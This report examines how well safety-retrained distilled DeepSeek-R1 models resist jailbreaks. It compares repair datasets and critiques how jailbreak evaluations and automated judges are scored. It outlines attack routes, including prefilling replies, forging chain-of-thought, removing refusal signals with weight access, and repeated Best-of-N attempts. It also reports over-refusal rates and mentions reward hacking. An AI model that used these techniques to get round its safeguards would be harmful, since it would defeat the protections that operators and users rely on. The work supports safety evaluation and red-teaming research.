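# How well safety-repaired DeepSeek-R1 models resist jailbreaks

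## What the repaired models are and what an attacker can control

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released the large language model DeepSeek-R1 and several smaller models that imitate it. A language model continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Companies turn such a model into an assistant by training it further on conversations, which normally includes teaching it to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons or abuse. The smaller R1 models were good at mathematics and coding but weak at refusing such requests. Several research groups have since tried to restore the refusals by training the models further on between about a thousand and some tens of thousands of example responses. This report calls the resulting models "repaired". It is an open question how well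 their refusals hold against someone who tries to break them.

DeepSeek replaced R1 with V3.1 in its own service in August 2025 and has since moved to V4.1-Flash, which it last updated in October 2026 (*Change Log*, 2026). Safety researchers still usually test on the R1 family because anyone can download the models and read their reasoning, and the smaller versions are cheap to retrain.

### How DeepSeek made R1 and its smaller versions

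An ordinary chat model begins its answer directly after the user's prompt. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, a long text in which it breaks the problem up, tries an approach, checks the result and often starts over. Then it writes the answer. Markers in the text separate the two parts, but the model produces both in the same way, one token at a time.

DeepSeek obtained this behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the model attempts each problem 16 times and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. R1-Zero, an early version, earned rewards only for correct answers and correct formatting. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition,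 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its responses grew longer throughout.

R1-Zero's output also mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek built R1 in several stages. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes them. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on a few thousand worked examples, applied reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to generate a much larger set of examples. It then fine-tuned the original base model on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. A last round of reinforcement learning covered a broad mix of prompts and included safety.

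The fine-tuning steps in that sequence are supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The trainer collects pairs of a prompt x and a desired response y, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the response becomes more probable. In symbols, training minimises

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the response. The loss is small when the model, given the prompt and the correct text so far, puts a high probability on the correct next token. Nothing in the formula refers to truth or harm. The model comes to resemble its examples, and it acquires refusals if the examples contain refusals.

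Distillation uses this kind of training to pass a large model's behaviour to a small one. The large model, or teacher, writes the responses, and the small model, or student, learns to reproduce them. DeepSeek used R1 as the teacher and took its students from two existing open model families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 800,000 samples of R1's output and applied no reinforcement learning afterwards. These two students have roughly eight and seven billion parameters, or weights, compared with 671 billion in R1.

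### Why the distilled models refuse so little

DeepSeek gave R1 safety training in its last round of reinforcement learning. The company assembled 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each labelled safe or unsafe under its guidelines, and used them to train a separate model to score the safety of R1's whole output, including the chain of thought. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek used rewards from learned scorers in only the final 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score well without behaving as its trainers intended.

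Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that there is no record of comparable safety training for the distilled models. These models may still have learned some of R1's caution from the text it wrote for them, and they do refuse some harmful requests. But that text consisted of 800,000 samples, the same number DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 before its safety training. If the two sets are the same, which seems likely, the distilled models learned from text that predates R1's safety training.

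"Lost refusals" is also a loose description of the smallest models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B are the names under which Meta and Alibaba publish versions without assistant training, so these two had few refusals to lose in the first place. The 70-billion-parameter student is different, since DeepSeek made it from Llama 3.3, which Meta had already trained to refuse. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared the two directly. They put the same harmful requests to both models, used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge on most of the tests, and reported the safety rate, meaning the share of responses that the judge rated safe. These are their figures in percent, with R1 itself for comparison:

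| Test | Size | Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled R1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench (requests against company policy or regulation) | 5,694 | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| MITRE (help with cyberattacks) | 377 | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Code interpreter (running harmful code) | 500 | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Spear phishing (deceiving a simulated victim) | 200 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The distilled model is less safe than its Llama parent on all four tests, but the four results don't deserve equal weight. Llama was already unsafe in almost all of the phishing test, and the drop there is about eight conversations out of 200. The 27-point drop on the code test is much harder to attribute to chance. On AIR-Bench the average drop is modest, but the distilled model did more than 20 points worse in categories such as security risks and 11 points better on hate and toxicity.

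Zhou and colleagues also tested both models for over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Llama complied fully with 96.8% of them and the distilled model with 94.8%. The distilled model refuses harmless requests about as often as Llama does but refuses harmful ones less often, which looks more like a weaker ability to tell the two apart than a general shift toward compliance.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning itself weakened Llama's safety training, in line with earlier work by Qi and colleagues on the side effects of supervised fine-tuning, but they did not test this separately. The missing safety stage is probably part of the explanation too, but it can explain only so much, because R1 went through that stage and still scored 7.4% on the cyberattack prompts, well below its student. By DeepSeek's own assessment, R1 without external filters has a "moderate"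 level of safety, comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so even a student that copied it perfectly would not have been especially safe.

### Four levels of access

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks use ordinary language, for instance by wrapping the request in a fictional scenario. Others use a search procedure to find a string of text that makes a harmful answer more likely. Both kinds depend on how much of the model's text the attacker can write.

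A reasoning model processes a conversation as one long string that holds the user's prompt, then the chain of thought, then the answer. It computes each next token from this string and keeps no separate record of which tokens it generated. If someone else writes the first line of its answer, it continues from that line just as it would from its own. Attackers therefore fall into four levels, depending on which parts of the string, or of the program that reads it, they can control.

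An attacker who controls **only the prompt** has the same access as anyone using a chat window. They can phrase the request in any way, disguise it as a puzzle or a coding task, spread it over several messages and try again after a refusal. The model writes everything after the prompt.

**The start of the answer.** In an attack called prefilling, the attacker also writes the opening words of the model's reply, and the model continues from them. Prefilling works well against ordinary chat models because their safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, a weakness known as shallow alignment. The training does little to stop a reply that already opens as though the model had agreed. A reasoning model answers after its chain of thought, so an attacker who prefills the answer either lets the model reason first or skips the reasoning.

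The attacker can write some or all of the **chain of thought**, the text that the model treats as its own reasoning (forged reasoning). This matters because the reasoning largely determines whether the model complies. Zhou and colleagues observed that R1 models usually refuse when the chain of thought concludes that a request is unsafe, and usually comply when the chain never addresses safety. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this connection in four models, including two distilled R1 models, by having each model write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and then five answers from each chain. In all four models, the answers varied much less once the chain was fixed.

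They then tested individual sentences. For one request about a crime, they started the distilled Llama model's reasoning with one of several opening sentences and let the model finish 15 times from each. Two openings that mean nearly the same thing gave average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same two openings gave 1.00 and 0.13 with the distilled Qwen model. The result shows how much an attacker could gain by controlling the reasoning, but not that one sentence can overturn any refusal, because they had picked prompts on which the model's decision was already unstable.

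An attacker who has the model's weights can do everything above and can also change the model. They can fine-tune it on examples of compliance, a risk that Guo and colleagues acknowledge for any public model, or interfere with the internal signals that accompany refusal. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed one such signal from four reasoning models, harmful compliance rose in all of them, although the models typically lost 5 to 30% of their scores on harmless reasoning tests. The weights also let an attacker calculate exactly how a change in the prompt would shift the probability of a harmful answer, which makes automated searches for jailbreaks far more efficient.

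Because DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and its distilled versions, anyone who downloads one has all four levels. A hosted service runs the model on the company's computers and lets users reach it through a website or an API (a connection for other programs), so it can withhold most of these levels. It can keep the weights private, accept only prompts, and hide the chain of thought, as OpenAI did with its first reasoning model, o1. It can also check prompts and responses.

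Operators do not always use these options. Since July 2024, DeepSeek has offered a test feature that lets developers supply the beginning of the model's reply, which gives them the start-of-answer level of control. DeepSeek added a safety check on inputs and outputs to its API in November 2026, but developers have to switch it on.

Filters of that sort don't come with the weights when someone downloads them. DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 takes this into account. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), the company will approve downloads separately from web and API access, and will test models being considered for download with the service's protections turned off.

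Refusals in the repaired models therefore cannot stop a determined person who holds the weights, since the kind of training that put the refusals in can also remove them. The repair has practical value when a company, school or hospital runs a repaired model on its own computers and lets other people use it. Those users may control only the prompt, or the operator may also let them prefill the reply. Attacks on the prompt, the answer and the reasoning all test whether the repair protects such an operator. They also show how deep the new training goes, since the training is fairly shallow if the model stops refusing once someone changes the first sentence of its reply.

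### Static benchmarks and adaptive attacks

Most measurements of these models come from static benchmarks, which give every model the same fixed list of prompts and judge the responses by a set rule. AIR-Bench, for example, has 5,694 requests. Fixed lists make models easy to compare and results easy to repeat. A static benchmark can also contain jailbreaks, and Zhou and colleagues used a collection of 810. But nobody wrote those prompts with the tested model in mind, so a good score shows only that the model resists those particular prompts.

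In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises or optimises the input against the model being tested, for example by rewording a request after each refusal or by running an automated search guided by the model's responses or weights. A successful attack proves that the model can be jailbroken. How much a failed attack shows about the model's resistance depends on how many attempts the attacker made, which of the four levels of access they had, and whether they knew how the repair worked. Ten attempts with only prompt access is a weak test, and a repaired model that passes it may still be jailbroken by an attacker who keeps trying for longer.

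## What a small safety dataset teaches the model

The groups that repaired the distilled R1 models mostly used the same method. They collected requests, many of them harmful, had a capable model write a chain of thought and a safe response for each, and fine-tuned a distilled model on the results. The smallest of their datasets, STAR-1, has 1,000 examples. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) document every step of its construction in *STAR-1*, and they trained the eight-billion-parameter model on it in 45 minutes with eight GPUs.

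### From 529,816 requests to 1,000 examples

Wang and colleagues began with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 public safety datasets, some written by people and the rest produced by language models or fill-in templates. BeaverTails and WildJailbreak supplied more than four fifths of them. The group removed the many near copies in three stages, matching them first by long runs of shared words, then by vocabulary, then by meaning. At each stage it also removed instructions that closely resembled questions in its own tests. This left 40,961 instructions.

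GPT-4o then sorted the instructions into eight categories, such as self-harm, privacy and criminal behaviour. The group had written a short policy for each category, with an objective and rules on when to refuse, when to offer a toned-down or educational answer and when to ask what the user meant. DeepSeek-R1 received each instruction with the policy for its category and wrote a chain of thought and an answer. R1 was prompted to cite the rules that applied, but to treat them as its own memory rather than something the user had sent.

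The finished training example contains only the instruction, the chain of thought and the answer, without the policy. A model that learns to reproduce the example therefore has to supply the rule itself. OpenAI had introduced this approach earlier, using private data, and called it deliberative alignment. In one of the published STAR-1 examples, a user wants to know where some witnesses live in order to threaten them. The chain of thought includes the reasoning that the harassment policy applies and that its first section calls for refusal. It also includes the option of adding a remark about other people's safety, and it ends with a decision to refuse firmly.

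The group next had GPT-4o grade all the examples from 0 to 10 on three criteria: whether the reasoning and answer were harmless, whether the reasoning used the relevant rules and no others, and whether it was logical and matched the answer. Only 2,368 examples, about 6%, scored 10 on all three. These were unevenly spread over sources and categories, so the group gave each example x a discard score

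P(x) = pₛ · p_c,

where pₛ is the share of the current examples that come from the same source as x, and p_c is the share in the same safety category. If either share is below average, the score is zero, which protects the rarer kinds of example. The group removed the example with the highest score, recalculated and repeated this until 1,000 remained.

Training ran for five epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 128 examples, for a total of just 40 updates to the model's weights.

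### What the training objective rewards

In a reasoning model's training examples the response has two parts, the chain of thought r and the answer a, so the supervised fine-tuning loss for a request x splits into two sums:

L = −Σ log p(rₜ | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) − Σ log p(aₜ | x, r, a₁ … aₜ₋₁).

The first sum runs over the tokens of R1's reasoning and the second over those of its answer. Wang and colleagues leave the request out of the loss, so the model does not learn to write harmful requests.

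Everything to the right of the vertical bars comes from the example, so at every training step the model predicts the next token after text that has been flawless so far. The loss rewards it for continuing towards a refusal after a good start, but never measures what it would do after a bad start, since no example contains one. The second sum has the same limitation. When the answer in an example is a refusal, the reasoning before it also favours refusal, so the model gets no practice at refusing after reasoning that favours compliance.

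In use, the model continues its own text, which can drift away from anything in the 1,000 training examples. Its behaviour then depends on its earlier training and on how broadly it has generalised from those examples. It may well have learned something general, such as recognising harmful requests at any point in its reasoning. But the training loss would be equally small if it had only learned how a refusal usually begins and continues.

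The grading step made the examples cleaner still. GPT-4o was instructed to give a safety score of 6 or 7 to a response with minor harmful elements that the rest largely made up for. A chain of thought that starts to plan a crime, notices the problem and turns back would probably score in that range, but Wang and colleagues discarded everything below 10. *AdvChain*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that models trained this way learn to imitate perfect reasoning scripts without learning to correct themselves, so small deviations grow as the reasoning goes on and end in harmful compliance or excessive refusal.

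### STAR-1's results by model size

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five distilled models and tested each on four lists. StrongREJECT has 313 requests that violate typical usage policies, and JBB-Behaviors has 100 requests for different kinds of misuse. The WildChat list consists of 370 toxic messages from real conversations with ChatGPT. The fourth list has 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection in which language models combined tactics that real users had tried. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, judged every response. These are the safety rates in percent, before and after the repair:

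| Distilled model | StrongREJECT | JBB-Behaviors | WildChat | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 18.2 → 93.3 | 19.0 → 96.0 | 52.7 → 87.0 | 53.2 → 84.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 36.1 → 99.0 | 37.0 → 98.0 | 58.4 → 88.4 | 50.0 → 87.6 |
| Llama 8B | 59.1 → 100.0 | 42.0 → 99.0 | 68.4 → 86.8 | 53.2 → 92.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 68.4 → 100.0 | 52.0 → 99.0 | 77.6 → 90.5 | 60.0 → 92.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 74.1 → 100.0 | 61.0 → 99.0 | 80.0 → 91.6 | 58.4 → 93.6 |

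Safety scores rose by 40 points on average, while scores on five reasoning tests fell by an average of 1.1 points, and by 3.0 points for the Qwen 7B model. The smallest model gained the most, mainly because it started lowest. The five models' average safety scores ranged from 35.8% to 68.4% before training and from 90.3% to 96.1% afterwards. The repaired models also scored higher than the ordinary assistant versions that Alibaba and Meta had trained to refuse. Alibaba's 7B assistant, for example, averaged 80.7% and reached only 57.2% on WildJailbreak.

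The repair was almost complete on StrongREJECT and JBB-Behaviors, where most requests are openly harmful. On the WildJailbreak prompts, the repaired 7B model still gave an unsafe response about one time in eight. WildJailbreak was also one of the 18 sources of training instructions. The group's decontamination should have removed close matches to the test prompts, but the model had probably seen similar tactics in training.

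The models also became too cautious. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, two repaired models averaged 68.9% on a score that counts a full answer as one and a partial refusal as half. All 1,000 STAR-1 instructions are harmful, so the data includes no examples of requests the model should answer. The group tried to fix this by having GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests into harmless ones with similar wording, such as changing a question about breaking into a house to one about breaking into a locked spreadsheet. Adding 915 of these with helpful answers raised the score to 78.1%, but the average safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

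### Three other repair datasets

Before STAR-1, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built the SafeChain dataset from WildJailbreak alone. They drew 50,000 prompts in equal numbers from four types: harmful and harmless requests, each either plain or in the style of a jailbreak. The distilled 70B model answered every prompt five times, without special safety instructions. If Llama Guard judged all five responses safe, they kept the prompt with one of the responses, and they ended up with 40,000 examples. This filter favours prompts that the 70B model already handled well, and it left more harmless prompts (22,112) than harmful ones.

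SafeChain's gains were much smaller than STAR-1's. The safety rate of the 7B model rose from 36.4% to 53.4% on StrongREJECT and from 49.6% to 61.2% on WildJailbreak, and the 8B model improved by about 15 points on each. However, SafeChain largely preserved the models' mathematics and coding scores.

Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2025) created *UnsafeChain* partly in reaction to that filter. They argue that a model needs to train on "hard" prompts, the ones that make it fail. They ran prompts through the distilled 8B model, used Llama Guard to flag unsafe responses, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite those as safe, helpful answers with step-by-step reasoning. A second Llama Guard check removed rewrites that were still unsafe. Of the 13,604 training examples, 10,000 come from WildJailbreak, and the rest include mathematics, programming and factual questions.

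Describing the dataset as hard prompts is not quite accurate. It includes 213 prompts from StrongREJECT, but only 126 StrongREJECT prompts had drawn unsafe responses, according to a smaller subset the group assembled to include all of them.

Tomar and colleagues also say that their data teaches models to recover from unsafe behaviour. As they describe the pipeline, however, each example contains the prompt, the corrected reasoning and the safe answer, without the original faulty response. No example therefore shows a response going wrong and then recovering. The model still learns something useful, which is to imitate good responses to difficult prompts.

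For *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 plain harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreak prompts. They too used DeepSeek-R1 to write the responses, but with a single short instruction to look for illegal or unethical risks while reasoning and to refuse clearly when a risk was apparent. They then deleted every response without an explicit refusal.

They had decided against detailed policies like those Wang and colleagues used. They observed that when R1 had policies to consult, it sometimes reasoned its way around the stricter rules by assigning a harmful request to a more lenient category. Wang and colleagues dealt with flawed reasoning after R1 had produced it, by discarding about 94% of what R1 wrote.

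Safety training lowered the RealSafe-R1 models' scores on plain StrongREJECT requests, where 0 means no harmful help and 1 means full compliance, from 0.44 to 0.00 for the 7B model and from 0.25 to 0.00 for the 32B model. But over-refusal was severe. On XSTest, the 7B model fully refused 88.8% of safe prompts, up from 8.4% before safety training, and 98.0% of unsafe ones, up from 35.5%. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues describe the increase in refusals of safe prompts as slight, but in their own results even the 32B model's rate rose from 4.8% to 18.8%.

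| Dataset | Examples | Source of prompts | Who wrote the reasoning | Jailbreak prompts in training | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 18 safety datasets | DeepSeek-R1, with a written policy | WildJailbreak among the sources | none |
| SafeChain | 40,000 | WildJailbreak | Distilled R1 70B, no safety instruction | 9,297 harmful, 11,056 harmless | 22,112 |
| UnsafeChain | 13,604 | WildJailbreak and five others | GPT-4.1, rewriting unsafe responses | most of the 10,000 from WildJailbreak | mathematics, code and factual questions |
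| RealSafe-R1 | 15,000 | PKU-SafeRLHF and JailbreakV-28k | DeepSeek-R1, told to refuse clear risks | 5,000 | none |

### Why dataset size does not explain the differences

Some of the largest reported gains come from the smallest dataset, but they can't be attributed to its size alone because the four repairs differ in nearly everything else, including the training procedure. SafeChain trained for two epochs in batches of eight, which is about 10,000 weight updates unless it combined batches, compared with 40 for STAR-1. RealSafe-R1 trained for one epoch at half STAR-1's learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the weights.

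Some groups compared datasets of the same size. Jiang and colleagues made a second version of SafeChain with the same 40,000 prompts, but replaced the R1-style responses with ordinary answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chat model. The 7B model trained on this version scored 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 53.4% for the one trained on SafeChain. This 42-point gap comes entirely from the responses. However, the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, dropped from 39.3% to 14.5%, while its scores on two other coding tests rose.

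Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model separately on a random 1,000 examples from SafeChain and on all 40,000. The average safety rates were 67.1% and 70.6%, a gain of 3.5 points from forty times as much data. They also drew a second set of 1,000 examples from their own pool, with an average grade of 7.7 out of 10. This set gave a rate of 83.9%, compared with 93.3% for the standard set, in which every example was graded 10. Quality as graded by GPT-4o clearly made a difference, but the grade combines three criteria, and the experiment cannot show which of them was responsible.

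The training procedure can matter more than any of this. Tomar and colleagues retrained the distilled models on STAR-1 and SafeChain under the same setup, using LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the model's weights and training small matrices added alongside them. After two epochs on STAR-1, the 7B model's safety rate on StrongREJECT was 31.0%, down from 32.0% before any repair. Wang and colleagues had reported 99.0% with the same data.

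Tomar and colleagues attribute similar discrepancies with SafeChain's published results to LoRA, a shorter limit on response length and different judge settings, among other things. They also report that training on 1,000 hard cases from UnsafeChain outperformed training on STAR-1 in 21 of 36 comparisons. This is weak evidence about the two datasets, because STAR-1 had hardly changed the 7B model under this setup.

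The full dataset did improve the 7B model under the same setup, raising it from 32.0% to 58.0% on StrongREJECT and from 60.8% to 74.8% on WildJailbreak. Both of these also supplied training prompts. The model stayed at 52% on JBB-Behaviors, which did not supply any.

### Which features of the examples matter

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, keeping the prompts and the number of examples the same while varying the responses. The harmful prompts combined 200 questions with 20 known jailbreak templates. For each style of response, they took 1,000 examples that a safety classifier had passed and added 100 harmless questions with R1's answers. They then fine-tuned three distilled R1 models and one newer Qwen model on each set.

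They then put 50 harmful questions to each model, once as written and once under each of two published jailbreak methods. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over the three conditions, for the distilled models:

| Responses in the training data | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 63.3 | 60.0 | 52.0 |
| R1's responses, no safety instruction | 38.0 | 36.0 | 31.3 |
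| R1 with RealSafe-R1's instruction | 14.7 | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| R1 with a stricter instruction to refuse at once | 6.7 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Short reasoning from GPT-4o | 7.3 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o working through a checklist of harms | 4.0 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| A fixed refusal with no reasoning | 63.3 | 34.7 | 26.7 |

Examples that a classifier has passed as safe are not enough, since the second row is far worse than the rows below it. To find out why, the group had OpenAI's o3 model look for faults in R1's reasoning. It found responses in which R1 never recognised the harm, wavered over whether to comply, or mentioned harmful details while reasoning, and others in which the answer contradicted the reasoning. The classifier removed most of these responses.

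One fault, which the group calls weak vacillation, became more common after filtering, rising from 33% to 66% of the examples. The reasoning firmly rejects the harmful request but then considers how to satisfy the harmless-looking framing around it, for instance by refusing in the voice of a character the user asked for. Such text contains nothing dangerous for a classifier to flag.

To test the effect of weak vacillation, the researchers fine-tuned the 7B model on sets of 250 examples. Removing every other fault did not improve the attack success rate, but removing weak vacillation as well lowered it from 45% to 21%. The training objective would lead one to expect this, since the model learns to reproduce the hesitation along with the refusal. When a new jailbreak prompt is elaborately framed, a habit of going along with the framing can turn into partial compliance. Deleting all faulty examples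 would have left only 6.6% of the data, so the researchers instead changed the instruction to R1, telling it to refuse immediately without looking for other ways to meet the request.

The length of the reasoning chains mattered little. GPT-4o's averaged about 155 tokens and did about as well as R1's, which averaged nearly 400 under the stricter instruction. Each figure in the table is based on 150 responses, so the difference between 6.7% and 7.3% is a single response. When the group compared the texts, they found that the extra words in the longer chains covered alternative readings of the request, such as whether the user was just curious, which rarely changed the verdict.

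When the training data contained a fixed refusal and no reasoning, the 7B model remained as easy to attack as before, and the 32B model's average on three reasoning tests dropped from 73.5% to 54.4%. In the group's examples, a model trained this way skips the reasoning when it recognises a harmful request, but reasons as usual and complies when it fails to recognise one. Wang and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they removed the reasoning from STAR-1. The 7B model's safety rate was 79.2% instead of 93.3%, and the smallest model's was 54.1% instead of 90.3%.

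These results do not prove that a model needs reasoning examples to refuse. SafeChain's comparison dataset of 40,000 plain answers without chain of thought produced safety rates above 95%, but the models trained on it lost more than half of their LiveCodeBench scores. Training on plain answers seems either to fail or to succeed while weakening some other abilities, perhaps depending on how much of this data the model gets.

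The group varied a few other conditions on the 7B model alone. Going from 100 to 1,000 safety examples reduced attack success substantially. Replacing GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher that wrote the short reasoning doubled the attack success rate from 7.3% to 14.7%, a larger effect than the slight one the group describes. The styles ranked in the same order under either teacher, with R1's uninstructed responses worst. A learning rate that was too low left the model unsafe, and one that was too high damaged both its safety and its reasoning.

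Training on just 100 harmless questions greatly reduced over-refusal. Without them, the 7B model refused up to 54.7% of harmless questions, although attacks succeeded even less often, between 1.3% and 2.0% of the time. With them, it refused 12% or less. Over-refusal would probably be higher on other kinds of questions, because all 100 came from XSTest and the test used 150 other questions from the same set. The 7B models from STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1, which were not trained on XSTest questions, refused 34% and 36% of the same 150 questions.

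## How the safety scores are made and what they leave out

Wang and colleagues reported that their repaired 1.5B model responded safely to 93.3% of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, which leaves 21 unsafe responses. Most published scores for repaired models come from a similar procedure, and every step involves a choice that can change the score.

### From a request to a percentage

The tester sends the model a request from the list as written. The model usually picks each token of its response at random, weighted by probability, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how much room there is for chance. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i, the probability of picking that token is

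pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

A high temperature evens out the token probabilities, and a low one puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring token. Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the model always takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). A second run should then give the same response as the first, but the test covers only one of the many responses the model could give.

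Llama Guard labelled each response safe or unsafe, and the share of safe labels became the published score. Some groups also count refusals with a program that searches the response for stock phrases such as "I can't help".

### Test prompts from the same public sources

The test and training requests come from the same small pool of public datasets. Wang and colleagues tried to separate them by removing training instructions that closely resembled their test questions.

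That protects the group's own tests but not the tests other groups run later. The instructions from which the group selected STAR-1 included 300 from HarmBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, and the *AdvChain* group later tested STAR-1 models on HarmBench. Attacks on the 1.5B model succeeded less often on HarmBench (19.5%) than on StrongREJECT (29.5%), as one would expect if the model had been trained on some of the requests. But attacks on the 7B model succeeded more often on HarmBench (8.0%) than on StrongREJECT (6.0%), so there is no clear sign that the overlap mattered.

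Some of STAR-1's 18 source datasets also share origins. Five took requests from a single collection, in which people hired by Anthropic tried to provoke a model into harmful output, and a sixth took its requests from one of those five. A test list can therefore contain no copies and still consist of the kinds of request that researchers have reused for years, while real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those kinds.

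### One attempt or several

Jiang and colleagues measured how much a test misses when it scores only one response per request. They gave several unrepaired models 60 StrongREJECT requests, drew five random responses to each, and counted the requests for which all five were safe. The last column of the table, calculated from their averages, shows how many requests would have had five safe responses if every request were equally hard and the responses were independent. All figures are percentages.

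| Unrepaired model | Safe responses, on average | Requests with five safe responses | Expected if all requests were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B | 35.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Distilled 70B | 60.0 | 33.3 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.7 | 78.3 | 72.2 |

DeepSeek-R1's average safety score is close to the repaired 1.5B model's 93.3%, yet R1 gave at least one unsafe response to more than a fifth of the requests. A repaired model with a similar average could easily do the same.

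The arithmetic of repeated attempts is simple when the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one says nothing about the next. Suppose one attempt succeeds 8% of the time. Then ten attempts all fail with probability 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%.

Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some requests are much easier to get through than others. Suppose 16% of requests succeed half the time and the rest never do. The average is still 8%, but ten attempts get through on only about 16% of requests. Any such variation pulls the result below 57%, because more of the extra attempts go to requests that always fail or have already succeeded. The table shows the same effect. Far more requests have five safe responses than the last column predicts, especially for the distilled models.

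An 8% success rate in a single-attempt test can mean anything from 8% to nearly 100% after ten attempts, depending on the requests and the attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance, the ten-attempt rate would be about 57%. With greedy decoding, ten identical requests produce the same response ten times, so the rate stays at 8%. An attacker who learns from each refusal can exceed 57%, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed than the first.

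### How often the judge is wrong

Jiang and colleagues chose Llama Guard after comparing four automatic judges with human labels, and Wang and colleagues followed their choice. Jiang's group collected 360 responses from six reasoning models, dropped the 88 that the human labellers marked as unsure, and checked the judges on the other 272. Llama Guard agreed with the human labels on 88.2%, a classifier made for HarmBench on 80.9%, OpenAI's moderation service on 80.5%, and a search for refusal phrases on 70.2%. These figures probably overstate how well the judges match human judgment, because the group removed almost a quarter of the sample for being hard to judge.

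The effect of such errors depends on how safe the model is. Let a be the true attack success rate, t the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

measured rate = t·a + f·(1 − a).

If a judge flags 85% of unsafe responses and 5% of safe ones, a model with a true unsafe rate of 60% will have a measured rate of 53%. A model with a true rate of 2% will have a measured rate of 6.6%, more than three times the true rate, and about three quarters of its flagged responses will be false alarms. The 21 unsafe verdicts on the repaired 1.5B model would fit this judge and a true rate of 2% about as well as they fit a flawless judge and a true rate of 6.7%.

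Attacks make judging harder because they change the text that the judge has to assess. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers ran five attacks on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests. People then labeled 6,642 of the responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, though the paper swaps the two percentages. On a subset with equal numbers of each, four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, did only slightly better than chance on average.

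This doesn't contradict the 88% that Jiang and colleagues measured, because the study's sample contains only responses that a judge had already flagged. It leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The study does show that automatic judges are poor at sorting doubtful responses, and attacks produce a lot of those. It can't show how many harmful responses the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the ones that judge passed.

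Repeated attempts also make false alarms more likely. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, submits a request with small random changes up to 10,000 times in this study, and counts as successful if the judge flags any response. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, 100 attempts on a model that gives only safe responses have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of producing an apparent success. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also rate as harmful. In one comparison, the correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

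Using several judges has limited benefit, because they often disagree and can be wrong even when they agree. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models and gave five judges from five companies 6,840 responses that an automatic scorer had flagged. GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% of them as harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed only 20.0%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between judges on individual responses and therefore reports results under several judges. In the Munich and Montréal study, human labels contradicted nearly unanimous judges on several requests.

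Judges also err in different directions. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that run over several messages, compares judges with human labels. Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT judge made this mistake far less often but agreed less with the human labels, especially on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models.

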